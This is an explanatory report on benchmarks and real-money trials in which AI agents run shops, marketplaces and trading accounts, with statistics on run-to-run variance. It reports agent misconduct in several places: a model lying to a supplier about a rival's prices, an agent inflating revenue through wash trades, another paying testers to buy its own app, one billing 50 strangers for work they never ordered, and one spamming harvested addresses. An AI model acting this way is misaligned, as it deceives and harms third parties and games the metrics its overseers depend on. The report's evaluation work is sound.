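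The score doesn't include these costs. Subtracting them would reduce Astra's gain over the year to $14,205 and Sol's to $13,824, shrinking Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381. Even the original lead is barely larger than the $1,074 margin of error that Andon Labs reports for Astra's score. Someone choosing a model to run a real machine would have good reason to choose Sol.

High costs also limit how often anyone can repeat the test. Five runs with Astra cost about $4,050, which would pay for 38 runs with Sol.

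### E-Commerce Bench and its fixed rules

E-Commerce Bench, a simulated marketplace that Fan and colleagues at Alibaba published in August 2026, uses fixed rules for both its customers and its 576 suppliers. The researchers based the products, prices and suppliers on data from Alibaba's shopping sites, Taobao and Tmall.

The environment calculates demand for a product by multiplying the usual sales in its category by factors for the price, the weekend, the month, any promotion the agent has joined, events such as storms, and the store's reputation. A store with the worst reputation gets 15% of the demand of one with the best, before any limit on market size.

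The environment then applies two limits to demand, one for the category and one for the whole store. If customers want to buy D units in total from a category with capacity κ, the environment multiplies demand by κ / (κ + D). With a capacity of 20, a demand of 20 units becomes 10 sales, and a demand of 180 becomes 18. An agent therefore can't sell more than 20 units a day in that category, however many similar products it lists. In one case from the experiments, a popular accessory had an expected demand of 128 units on a promotion Saturday, and the two limits reduced this to 9 sales.

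Bargaining matters as much here as it does in Vending-Bench. One supplier asked ¥149.81 for an item that sells for about ¥199.75, and its hidden minimum was ¥101.27. Before other costs, an agent that accepts the first offer makes about ¥50 per item, while one that gets the supplier down to the minimum makes about ¥98. The supplier becomes firmer if the agent raises its offers quickly.

Profit also arrives late, because the agent pays for stock immediately but the marketplace holds customers' money for nine days after each order ships. In one example, an order that cost ¥2,447 brought in no cash until day 16. An agent can go bankrupt in the meantime even if every sale is profitable, because the run ends after ten consecutive days with an overdrawn account. The final score includes money the marketplace still holds but not the value of unsold stock, which the first Vending-Bench score did include.

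Fan and colleagues ran 18 models five times each. GPT-5.6 Sol turned its starting ¥100,000 into ¥1,431,425 on average, and Claude Fable 5 came second with about ¥805,000. Three models lost money, and the weakest, Qwen3.5-Plus, ended with about ¥1,100. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, and the averages include them.

Most of the authors work on the team that makes Alibaba's Qwen models, and they rank their own Qwen3.8-Max-Preview first among the ten open-weight entries, whose trained weights anyone can download. It made ¥416,252, 38% more than the next one, GLM 5.2. They disclose their connection to Qwen, and the model came fifth overall, behind four proprietary models, so the environment doesn't guarantee it a win. They have also published their code so that others can repeat the test.

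The people who set the rules also choose the settings for every competing model. GLM 5.2 made about ¥301,000 at its "high" reasoning setting and ¥115,000 at "max", so Qwen's lead over it is 38% or more than 250%, depending on which setting is used. An independent team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a simulated export shop built by a second Alibaba team. Average final net worth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488 across 15 models.

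Five models appear both in E-Commerce Bench and near the top of Andon Labs' September leaderboard, so it's possible to compare their results.

| Model | Vending-Bench 2 | E-Commerce Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ¥259,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ¥1,431,000 |
| GLM 5.2 | $8,314 | ¥301,000 (high) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ¥258,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | ¥702,000 |

Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they agree and −1 when one reverses the other, is exactly 0 for these five models. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two tests may have used different reasoning settings. Still, if both environments measured the same general business ability, Opus 4.7 should not beat GPT-5.6 Sol in one and make less than a fifth as much in the other.

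One possible reason is the size of the two businesses. A single vending machine soon has all the stock it can sell, and after that the money accumulates. On the marketplace, an agent can put its profit into more products and more stores, so an aggressive buyer gains much more from an early success. GPT-5.6 Sol opened an average of nine stores over the year, counting ones it closed and reopened, although only four could trade at once.

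### Persuadable suppliers and fixed ones

Fan and colleagues give two reasons for not letting a language model set suppliers' prices. The prices vary from run to run even if the agent does the same thing. A persuasive agent can also get the model to sell below a supplier's minimum price, and the business test then measures how well the agent manipulates language models.

The second problem has occurred in practice. Andon Labs reports that in one Vending-Bench 2 run, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a new supplier a list of prices that it falsely said its current supplier charged. The current supplier had refused to give those discounts, but the new supplier matched them. The same message would have achieved nothing in E-Commerce Bench, because whether an offer is accepted there depends on the numbers in the offer, not on the claims that accompany it.

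E-Commerce Bench uses a language model to write the suppliers' messages, but only after the rules have decided what the supplier will do. The environment refuses a deal if the price accepted in the message differs from the supplier's current offer by more than ¥0.005. The wording and the advertised delivery times can still vary between runs. Agents look for signs of fraud in the wording, so the suppliers still introduce some randomness.

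Fixed rules also leave much of a buyer's skill unmeasured, including skill at honest negotiation. A real wholesaler may give a discount to an agent that mentions a competing offer, promises larger orders or takes old stock. In a rule-based market, these tactics work only if a programmer anticipated them.

Fixed rules are also easier to memorize. The list of suppliers is public and the same in every run, and 152 of the 576 are frauds. A future model trained on the code could avoid all the frauds from the first day. Fable 5.2's memory of the Vending-Bench paper shows that models can memorize this kind of material. Lifelike suppliers played by a model are harder to memorize, but their behaviour depends on that model. If its maker withdraws it and the evaluators have to use another, old and new scores are no longer comparable.

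The rule-based market is the safer choice for deciding which of two agents is better. Results with lifelike suppliers are probably a better guide to how an agent would deal with real ones, but only if the suppliers can refuse offers. A language-model supplier with a minimum price enforced by the software would keep most of the realism and prevent the worst manipulation.

### When the other firms are agents too

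Competitors can change the results as much as suppliers do. Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents have machines at the same location and compete for customers. In September 2026, it tested three new models on both versions. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 alone and $10,530 in the arena, a drop of 27%. Grok 4.7 fell by 25%, from $10,537 to $7,930, and Opus 5.5 by only 12%, from $9,235 to $8,094. Grok therefore finished $1,302 ahead of Opus alone but $164 behind it in the arena, though four arena games are too few to show that this order would last.

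*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee trade with two farms, two roasters and two retailers, each run by a language model agent whose goal is to maximize the firm's profit. The farms sell raw beans to the roasters, the roasters sell roasted coffee to the retailers, and the retailers sell it to customers simulated by an equation. Any firm can write to any other and make it an offer.

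The model under test runs one of the roasters for 90 days and starts with $7,000. The other five firms use Claude Sonnet 5.5. Raw beans keep for 60 days and roasted coffee for 21, so a roaster that buys too much has to throw some away. The score is net income, which is revenue minus the cost of the goods sold, running costs and interest. At the end, the environment lowers the value of unsold stock to recent market prices if those are below what the roaster paid. This avoids the overvaluation in the first version of Vending-Bench.

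| Roaster | Net income (mean of three runs) | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | $35,560 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | $45,778 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | $37,276 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | $28,272 | 29% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | $22,823 | 28% |
| Rule-based program | $3,163 | $20,735 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | $24,872 | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | $32,338 | 18% |
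| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | $23,125 | 8% |
| Program that does nothing | −$2,806 | $0 | 0% |

The two simple programs are reference policies for judging the models' results. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost money, but about $2,600 less than a roaster that never trades. Three of the eight models earned less than a program that follows a few sensible rules about stock and prices.

GPT-6 Astra did well partly because it automated its work. It wrote a script that accepted any offer above a minimum price, paid the bills that were due and put the remaining stock up for sale. Claude Opus 5.5 instead kept long notes and typed its commands one by one. Its revenue from coffee was slightly higher than Sonnet 5.5's, but it kept only 24 cents of each dollar after paying for its goods, compared with Sonnet's 52.

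Sonnet got its margin by selling at high prices, as Astra did, and by buying beans for about $4 a kilogram while the other models paid $5 to $7. Its offers were on average 15% below the farms' asking prices, compared with 2% to 9% for the other models. The farms refused many of Sonnet's offers but gradually lowered their prices, since they had only two roasters to sell to. Sugiura and colleagues point out that most of Sonnet's lead was money the farms would otherwise have earned. Sonnet did not make the coffee trade as a whole much more productive.

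The farms were also copies of Sonnet 5.5, at a lower reasoning setting. Sonnet may have bargained so well because it was good at predicting how a version of itself would respond, or because Sonnet gives in easily as a seller and no other agent pushed the farms hard enough. If the farms had bargained harder, Astra's lead in revenue could have put it first.

Sugiura and colleagues tested a rival's influence more directly by giving both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 and varying the model that ran the second one. Astra's strategy for meeting the target was to swap goods with the other roaster at inflated prices, which required the other roaster to agree. Such swaps took place in all three runs when Astra also ran the second roaster, adding $30,000 to each firm's revenue in one run, but in none of the runs with Sonnet 5.5.

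## Shops and trading accounts run with real money

Customers of a real shop, unlike simulated ones, don't follow a formula that an agent could exploit or memorize. But the evaluator can't rerun the same month with a different model or compare the shop with an identical one. The result also depends on staff who rescue the agent from its mistakes and on some customers who try to cause them.

### Project Vend

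In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its instructions were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

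Only part of this business was real. The customers were Anthropic employees who paid for what they took, but Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and Claudius's emails did not reach anyone outside the experiment. Andon Labs staff also restocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

Claudius lost money. Its funds fell most sharply when it bought a large batch of metal cubes, which had become a craze in the office, and sold them for less than it had paid. It often quoted prices without looking up costs. It ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, though six cans cost $15 online. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

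Customers also talked Claudius into discounts and free goods. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly every customer was on the staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius but expected better tools and instructions to fix many of the failures. Claudius received both in the second phase, along with newer models.

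### Model or tools?

The second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), appeared that December. By then the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. Many things had changed along the way:

- Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7.
- Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering.
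- It had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product.
- A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets, and a third designed and sold T-shirts and other branded goods.
- Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it easier to sell some metal cubes at a profit.
- Anthropic's employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

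Anthropic counts the compulsory research among the most effective changes, but is much less impressed by the chief executive, Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each of which cost the shop the full price of an item. Cash approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

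The new tools and procedures probably explain much of the improvement, because they address the worst failure of the first phase. An agent that can see it paid $60 for a cube is less likely to sell it for $40. But a better model might also have checked the cost without being required to. To separate the effect of the tools from that of the model, Anthropic would have had to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools, each for long enough to average out good and bad weeks. It did neither, because its aim was to improve the shop and find out what went wrong.

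The later profits also depended on human help. Claudius still had no way to pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. Staff delivered the goods and got the agents out of bad agreements. In one case, Claudius and Cash were ready to agree in advance on a price for 400 pounds of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

### Office machines and a newsroom

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. By August 2025, agents using six different language models had sold more than $14,000 of goods to over 500 people. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff regularly stepped in.

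At each site, people usually tried to fool the agent several times a day. Andon welcomed these attempts as free safety testing but accepted that they made the businesses less realistic. During one "happy hour", an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 offered everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck, and sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The agent later estimated that the orders would cost about $493,000 to fill and had brought in $40. It asked Andon for guidance and then cancelled orders from the promotion.

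The final balance is a poor measure of this agent's judgment. Honouring the orders would have bankrupted the agent, but it could cancel them, so they barely affected its balance. A simulator would have applied the same rule to every agent, whereas here the outcome depended on someone warning about the problem and on the customers not pursuing the matter.

The agent faced a harsher test in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where Anthropic invited reporters to try both the original setup and the newer one. Futurism reports that the shop started with $1,000 and that its purchases included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

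At about the same time, a similar pair of agents, one running the shop and one acting as chief executive, was making money in Anthropic's offices. The difference in results is probably due more to the customers than to the agents, because the reporters had just begun trying to ruin the shop, which Anthropic's staff had mostly stopped doing.

### A store and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift and household-goods store in San Francisco. The company gave Luna, an agent based on Claude models, $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the store's chief executive, since it chooses the products and their prices. Luna also interviewed about 20 job applicants by video call with its camera off.

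bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reports that the store had lost about $13,000 when its first results were published, and that Luna calculated it needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that the budget was down to just over $60,000 after five months. Revenue was about $20,000, or roughly $130 a day, and the AI had also cost about $20,000. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

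Even the remaining $60,000 probably overstates how well the store has done. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, and the AI cost another $20,000. The store took in $20,000 in revenue and used about $40,000 of its budget, so after rent and the AI only about $2,500 would be left for stock, furnishings and wages. Luna had hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026). Andon Labs almost certainly paid some of the costs separately, so a reader can't calculate the store's true loss from its balance.

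It is also unclear how much of the store Luna runs itself. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that a worker dismissed in August had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy. Andon's staff told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon also had to step in several times over labour rules. One clerk told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist.

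The model running the store also changes over time. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* quotes Petersson as saying that Andon will switch to better models as they appear and hopes one will eventually make a profit. Luna was already using Claude Fable 5 by July. If sales rise next spring, the new model could be the reason, but so could a better spot for the candles or more people knowing about the store.

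Andon compared seven models on one decision by replaying the dismissal case with each of them, using the same employee and the same record of lateness. Evaluators could do this with any recorded decision. They couldn't compare models on the store's profit this way, because a different decision in May would have led to different customers, stock and staff in June.

A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm the same month has done no better. Its agent, Mona, used Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona spent more than $16,000 in the café's first weeks and sold $5,700 of food and drink. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish on the menu. Andon blamed the model's context window, because Mona lost access to earlier orders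 once they no longer fitted in it.

The café's early losses included setup costs, so they showed little about whether it could cover its running costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that most days in November had fewer than 10 purchases, and on many of those days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

Vending-Bench supplies customers automatically, but Luna and Mona have to attract their own. High profit in the simulation is therefore no evidence that an agent can attract customers, which seems to be where these two businesses fail.

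### Businesses with one to three days to earn

In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs, a research group, put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of GutCheck, an iPhone app already on sale, and told it to grow the business as much as possible in 24 hours. The agent had a computer, an email account and $350. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports no new revenue, an increase from 61 to 66 users, and a final balance of $250.50. The full title gives the loss as $447, presumably because it adds the cost of running the model to the $99.50 drop in the balance.

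The agent spent most of the day looking for somewhere to advertise. Bot detection kept it off several websites, and it couldn't authenticate its advertising accounts. It then set up a $99.50 campaign to recruit 50 app testers and encouraged the testers to buy the app, so that its own money would raise the number of users and sales. Some of its trouble came from the harness. The service for issuing payment cards was broken, and the agent lost three of its 24 hours to a computer crash.

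In the next trial, seven agents started new businesses with $300 each and had 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), published in September, reports revenue of $0, excluding $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together, the agents sent 2,797 emails and spent $359.80 of their $2,100.

Qwen 3.8 offered to check people's software for faults. When email providers blocked its messages, it sent 50 strangers invoices totaling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from an online forum and repeatedly advertised a résumé service to them. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and cancelled the invoices. Muse, Meta's model, was inactive for more than 40 hours.

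GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to a sale. etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026) reports that the model spent $58 on advertising, attracted 48 visitors and received one $19 order, which the customer never paid for. Bottleneck Labs itself counts only 11 genuine visitors across all seven businesses, so most of the 48 may not have been people.

These trials are too short to show that the agents can't run a business. Many good businesses earn nothing in their first three days, and the trials didn't include a person with the same $300 and instructions for comparison. Even if each agent had a one-in-three chance of making a sale, all seven would fail about 6% of the time. The trials also can't rank the models, since every model earned nothing.

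Real-money runs are better evidence about behaviour and costs. One batch of false invoices shows that an agent will send them in this situation, but not how often. The AI cost $2,833 in total over the three days, so the average agent would have needed sales of at least $135 a day to cover its own running costs.

Revenue would also have been an unreliable way to pick a winner, because one stranger paying a $49 invoice by mistake would have put Qwen 3.8 first.

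### Alpha Arena

An agent with a trading account doesn't need to find customers, because it can always buy or sell at the market price. Nof1, a company that develops AI for financial markets, ran a trading contest called Alpha Arena for 17 days in October and November 2025. Six language models each received $10,000 of real money and the same instructions. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and let traders bet with borrowed money on a rise or a fall.

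| Model | Final return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

A follow-up season later that autumn moved to US stocks and ran each model under several sets of rules. An early version of xAI's Grok 4.20, entered anonymously, finished first.

Nof1 argues that markets make good tests because they keep changing, other traders try to counter a model's trades, and no model can have memorized next week's prices. These points are true, and real orders also involve fees and delays that a simulation may leave out. But 17 days is still too short to distinguish skill from luck.

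### How long a trading record has to be

The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk. It is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns, and is usually stated per year. An account that beats the safe return by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Borrowing money to double every bet leaves the ratio about the same, because it doubles both the average and the standard deviation.

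To test whether the average could be luck, statisticians divide it by its standard error, and call the result t. If returns in different years are independent, the standard error of an average over T years is the standard deviation divided by √T. Therefore:

t = Sharpe ratio × √T

A trader with no skill reaches a t-statistic of 2 only about 2% of the time, and many researchers use 2 as the minimum for taking a result seriously. The t-statistic is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years traded. Cryptocurrency markets never close, so 17 days is 17/365 of a year, which has a square root of about 0.216. A trader would therefore need an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 / 0.216, or about 9.3, to reach a t-statistic of 2 in 17 days.

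| Annual Sharpe ratio | Record needed for t = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 3 | About 5 months |
| 9.3 | 17 days |

A professional who kept up a Sharpe ratio of 2 for years would be exceptional. For a given ratio, only a longer record raises the t-statistic. Checking the account every minute instead of every day doesn't help, because the average return per minute is tiny compared with the movement in that minute.

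Qwen3 Max's 22% return would have a t-statistic of at least 2 only if the standard deviation of its return over the 17 days were 11% or less, or about 2.7% a day. Bitcoin alone often moves by 2% in a day, and these agents were trading with borrowed money.

The evidence is even weaker because Qwen was singled out after it had won. Among six independent traders with no skill, the best would have a t-statistic of about 1.3 on average, which over 17 days corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of nearly 6. The six accounts lost 28% on average, with a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. Qwen finished about 1.5 standard deviations above that average, close to the 1.3 that is typical for the best of six random draws. Qwen may have been the best trader, but the final results look much as they would if the models had differed only in luck.

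The heavy losses are somewhat more informative. Four of six accounts lost at least 31%, and an agent that bet enough to lose 63% in 17 days managed risk badly, even if it was also unlucky. Evaluators can also learn more from individual decisions than from the final balance. An agent may make hundreds of trades in that time, enough to measure how much it pays in fees or how often it ignores its own plan for closing a losing trade.

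### Replayed markets and live ones

StockBench, a 2025 benchmark, replays past prices instead. Each agent starts with $100,000 and trades the shares of 20 large US companies over four months of 2025, using each day's prices and news. Most models struggled to beat a simple baseline of buying the shares and holding them.

Replaying lets researchers run each agent many times and average out the randomness in its choices, but not the luck of the period, because every run faces the same four months. An agent that tends to buy technology shares will do well in every replay if those shares rose. By the formula above, four months still requires a Sharpe ratio of about 3.5. Replays also go out of date, because the training data for later models may show which shares rose.

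Agent Market Arena, also from 2025, tests agents live on shares and cryptocurrencies. It combined several agent designs with several language models and found that the design affected trading behaviour and results more than the model did. Alpha Arena couldn't have detected this because it gave every model the same harness.

A fairer live contest would run several copies of each agent for at least a year and compare them by the daily difference between their returns. If bitcoin falls by 5% and two agents hold the same amount of it, both lose equally, and the difference is 0. Subtracting removes the market movements that affect both agents equally, so a real difference in skill shows up sooner. The same formula applies to the differences, and it could still take years to tell apart two agents that trade in similar ways.

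## How much scores vary from run to run

Evaluators can rerun a simulated business, unlike a month in a real shop, as often as their budget allows, which is usually about five times. The results can vary enormously. Fan and colleagues ran Qwen3.7-Max through the same simulated year five times, and it finished with between ¥6,290 and ¥358,790. On average it made three and a half times as much as the older Qwen3.6-Plus, but its worst run was below all five of the older model's, so a test with one run of each could have ranked either model first.

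### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation comes from the model's random choice of words. In E-Commerce Bench, for example, fast shipping costs twice as much as standard shipping and cuts returns by a quarter. In most runs, the agent used one speed for at least 98% of its parcels. But for nine of the 18 models, the share of fast shipments differed by more than 30 percentage points between runs. These models apparently settled on a speed more or less by chance and kept it all year.

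An evaluator could reduce the randomness between runs by making the model always choose its most likely next word, but some would probably remain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) notes that machine-learning software on graphics processors can give different results even with a fixed random seed.

The environment may add its own randomness, such as the noise in Vending-Bench's daily sales. E-Commerce Bench uses the same seed for every run, so two agents that took the same actions would end the year with the same amount of money.

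Suppliers played by a language model, as in Vending-Bench, also make scores vary between runs, and a seed usually doesn't control them. E-Commerce Bench largely avoids this by using fixed rules for prices and deals.

Finally, early events can magnify all these differences. In one Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet thought its first orders had arrived when they were still on the way. It failed to stock the machine and gave up on the business, and the run ended after about 18 simulated days. The same mistake in month ten would have cost it only a few days' sales.

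### How compounding produces heavy tails

When a business reinvests its profits, its gains and losses compound. Suppose a simulated shop starts with $500, and each month its balance either rises by 60% or falls by 20%, with equal probability. The balance grows by 20% a month on average, so the average balance after a year is $500 × 1.2¹², or about $4,460.

A typical run earns much less. With six good months and six bad ones, the shop ends with 500 × 1.6⁶ × 0.8⁶, or about $2,200. Only the 19% of runs with at least eight good months finish above the average, and they account for 63% of it. The shop ends with about $140,000 in the luckiest possible year and $34 in the unluckiest.

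This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that rare extreme results account for much of the average. If the shop instead gained or lost a fixed number of dollars each month, good and bad years would balance out, and the typical result would equal the average.

Heavy tails make small samples misleading. In this example, all five runs of a five-run test would score below the true average 34% of the time. In most of the other tests, at least one lucky run would raise the sample average, often well above the true average.

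The effect is weaker in a business that soon reaches a limit, such as a single vending machine, than in one that can keep opening stores.

### Which average answers which question

Suppose an agent starts each of five runs with $500 and ends four of them with $2,000 and one with $40,000. The mean is $9,600, the median is $2,000, and the geometric mean is about $3,640.

The mean is the right figure for someone who plans to run many such businesses and pool the money. If one in five reaches $40,000, a hundred businesses would make about $960,000 in total. The median is better for someone who will run only one and wants to know what will probably happen.

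The geometric mean describes compound growth. The agent multiplied its money by 4 in four runs and by 80 in the fifth. If these had been five consecutive years, with all the money carried forward, the starting amount would have been multiplied by 4⁴ × 80, or 20,480. Multiplying the money by about 7.28 every year gives the same total, so the geometric mean is about 7.28 × $500, or $3,640.

Andon Labs' leaderboard for Vending-Bench 2 lets readers switch between the arithmetic and geometric means. This is useful because an agent with one very high-scoring run can lead by arithmetic mean but trail by geometric mean. With only five runs, an evaluator could also publish all five balances, as Fan and colleagues do in a chart.

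### The spread in two business simulations

In the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final net worth averaged $2,218 over five runs, with a low of $476. Backlund and Petersson report that only three of the runs ended above the starting $500. The other two therefore ended between $476 and $500, and the three successful runs must have averaged about $3,375. The standard deviation was at least 70% of the mean.

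Statisticians call this ratio, the standard deviation divided by the mean, the coefficient of variation. It allows comparisons between scores in different currencies.

E-Commerce Bench leaves mainly the agents' own variation, but there is still a lot of it:

| Model | Mean (¥ thousand) | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431 | 314 | 0.22 | 0 of 5 |
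| Claude Fable 5 | 805 | 188 | 0.23 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 702 | 689 | 0.98 | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 416 | 111 | 0.27 | 0 of 5 |
| GLM 5.2 (high) | 301 | 124 | 0.41 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259 | 111 | 0.43 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258 | 266 | 1.03 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 130 | 130 | 1.00 | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1.1 | 11 | 10 | 4 of 5 |

Fixed rules make the market fairer, but an agent's scores still vary from run to run. The median coefficient of variation across all 18 models is about 0.5.

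Some leads are still large enough to trust. GPT-5.6 Sol finished ¥626,000 ahead of Claude Fable 5, which is 3.8 times the standard error of the difference. The standard error of a five-run mean is the standard deviation divided by √5, and the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview led GLM 5.2 by ¥115,000, which is only 1.5 standard errors, so five more runs of each could easily reverse their order.

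Other measures in E-Commerce Bench can vary even more from run to run than the monetary scores. For 15 of the 18 models, the share of spending that went to fraudulent suppliers had a standard deviation larger than its mean. A model's rank on this measure may depend on a few orders.

### How to count bankrupt runs

Leaving the ten bankrupt runs out of E-Commerce Bench's averages would change the ranking. GPT-5.5's two bankrupt runs ended on day 17, before any of their revenue was available to spend. If those two runs ended with almost nothing, its other three must have averaged about ¥1.17 million. Counting only the runs that avoided bankruptcy would move GPT-5.5 from third place to second, ahead of Claude Fable 5, which never went bankrupt.

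An average of the surviving runs shows only how much the agent makes if it gets through the year. Someone about to give an agent money also needs to know how likely it is to get through. The clearest report includes each bankrupt run in the mean at its closing balance and gives the number of bankruptcies beside it. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 both averaged just under ¥260,000, but Opus 4.6 went bankrupt in two of its five runs and Opus 4.7 in none.

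The other averages work poorly when some runs go bankrupt. With two failures in five runs, the median is still a successful run, but a third failure makes it a failed one. The geometric mean is very sensitive to a failed run's exact closing balance. Four runs of $10,000 and one of $10 have a geometric mean of about $2,510. If the failed run ended with $1 instead, it would fall to $1,580, and at $0 it would be zero. The geometric mean also doesn't work for negative balances, and Qwen3.5-Plus must have had at least one, because five positive balances with a mean of ¥1,100 couldn't have a standard deviation of ¥11,000.

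Secondary measures can also leave out runs that go bankrupt early. Fan and colleagues measure learning by whether an agent gets better prices when it reorders an item from the same supplier. GPT-5.5's bankrupt runs never placed a repeat order, so its learning score comes only from its three successful runs.

Five runs are too few to estimate the risk of bankruptcy well. A model that goes bankrupt 20% of the time has a 33% chance of surviving all five runs, and one that goes bankrupt 45% of the time still has about a 5% chance. If Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were equally likely to go bankrupt, two bankruptcies in their ten combined runs would both come from the same model 44% of the time.

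### Who leads Vending-Bench 2

In September 2026, Andon Labs' leaderboard listed five-run averages of $15,515 ± 1,074 for GPT-6 Astra, $11,182 ± 2,094 for Claude Opus 5 and $10,937 ± 1,181 for Claude Opus 4.7. The table doesn't label the number after the ±. It can be used directly to compare averages if it is a standard error, but if it is the standard deviation of the five runs, the standard error is only 45% as large.

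| Comparison | Difference in mean | Standard errors apart, if ± is a standard error | Standard errors apart, if ± is a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra and Opus 5 | $4,333 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Astra and Opus 4.7 | $4,578 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 | $245 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra (tenth place) | $3,839 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

The ± is probably a standard error, though the evidence is indirect. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, which tests whether models can draw floor plans from photographs, labels its error bars as standard errors. However, the charts in the original Vending-Bench paper use standard deviations.

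The size of the numbers also suggests that they are standard errors. If they were standard deviations, the typical coefficient of variation among the top ten models would be 0.13, and GPT-5.6 Terra's would be 0.05. That would be surprisingly consistent for a year of bargaining with suppliers played by a language model. If they are standard errors, the typical coefficient is about 0.3, closer to the 0.5 in E-Commerce Bench. This isn't proof, because a vending machine's limited sales should make its results vary less than those in E-Commerce Bench.

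With only five runs per model, the standard errors are rough estimates, so a difference must be about 2.4 standard errors, rather than the usual 2, for chance to produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The ± is probably a standard error, in which case Astra's lead over Opus 5 falls short of that threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, which is the range of values reasonably compatible with the results, then runs from about −$1,400 to $10,100. If the ± is instead a standard deviation, the interval is roughly $1,800 to $6,900, and Astra's lead meets the threshold.

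Astra's lead over third-place Opus 4.7 is better established than its lead over second-place Opus 5, because Opus 4.7's results varied less. Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 can't be told apart on either reading. From second place to tenth, no model is two standard errors ahead of the next.

The number of runs is also slightly unclear. The leaderboard lists five runs, but a September post by Andon Labs shows the same averages for Astra and Opus 5 in a chart labelled as an average of six. One extra run would make little difference to these comparisons.

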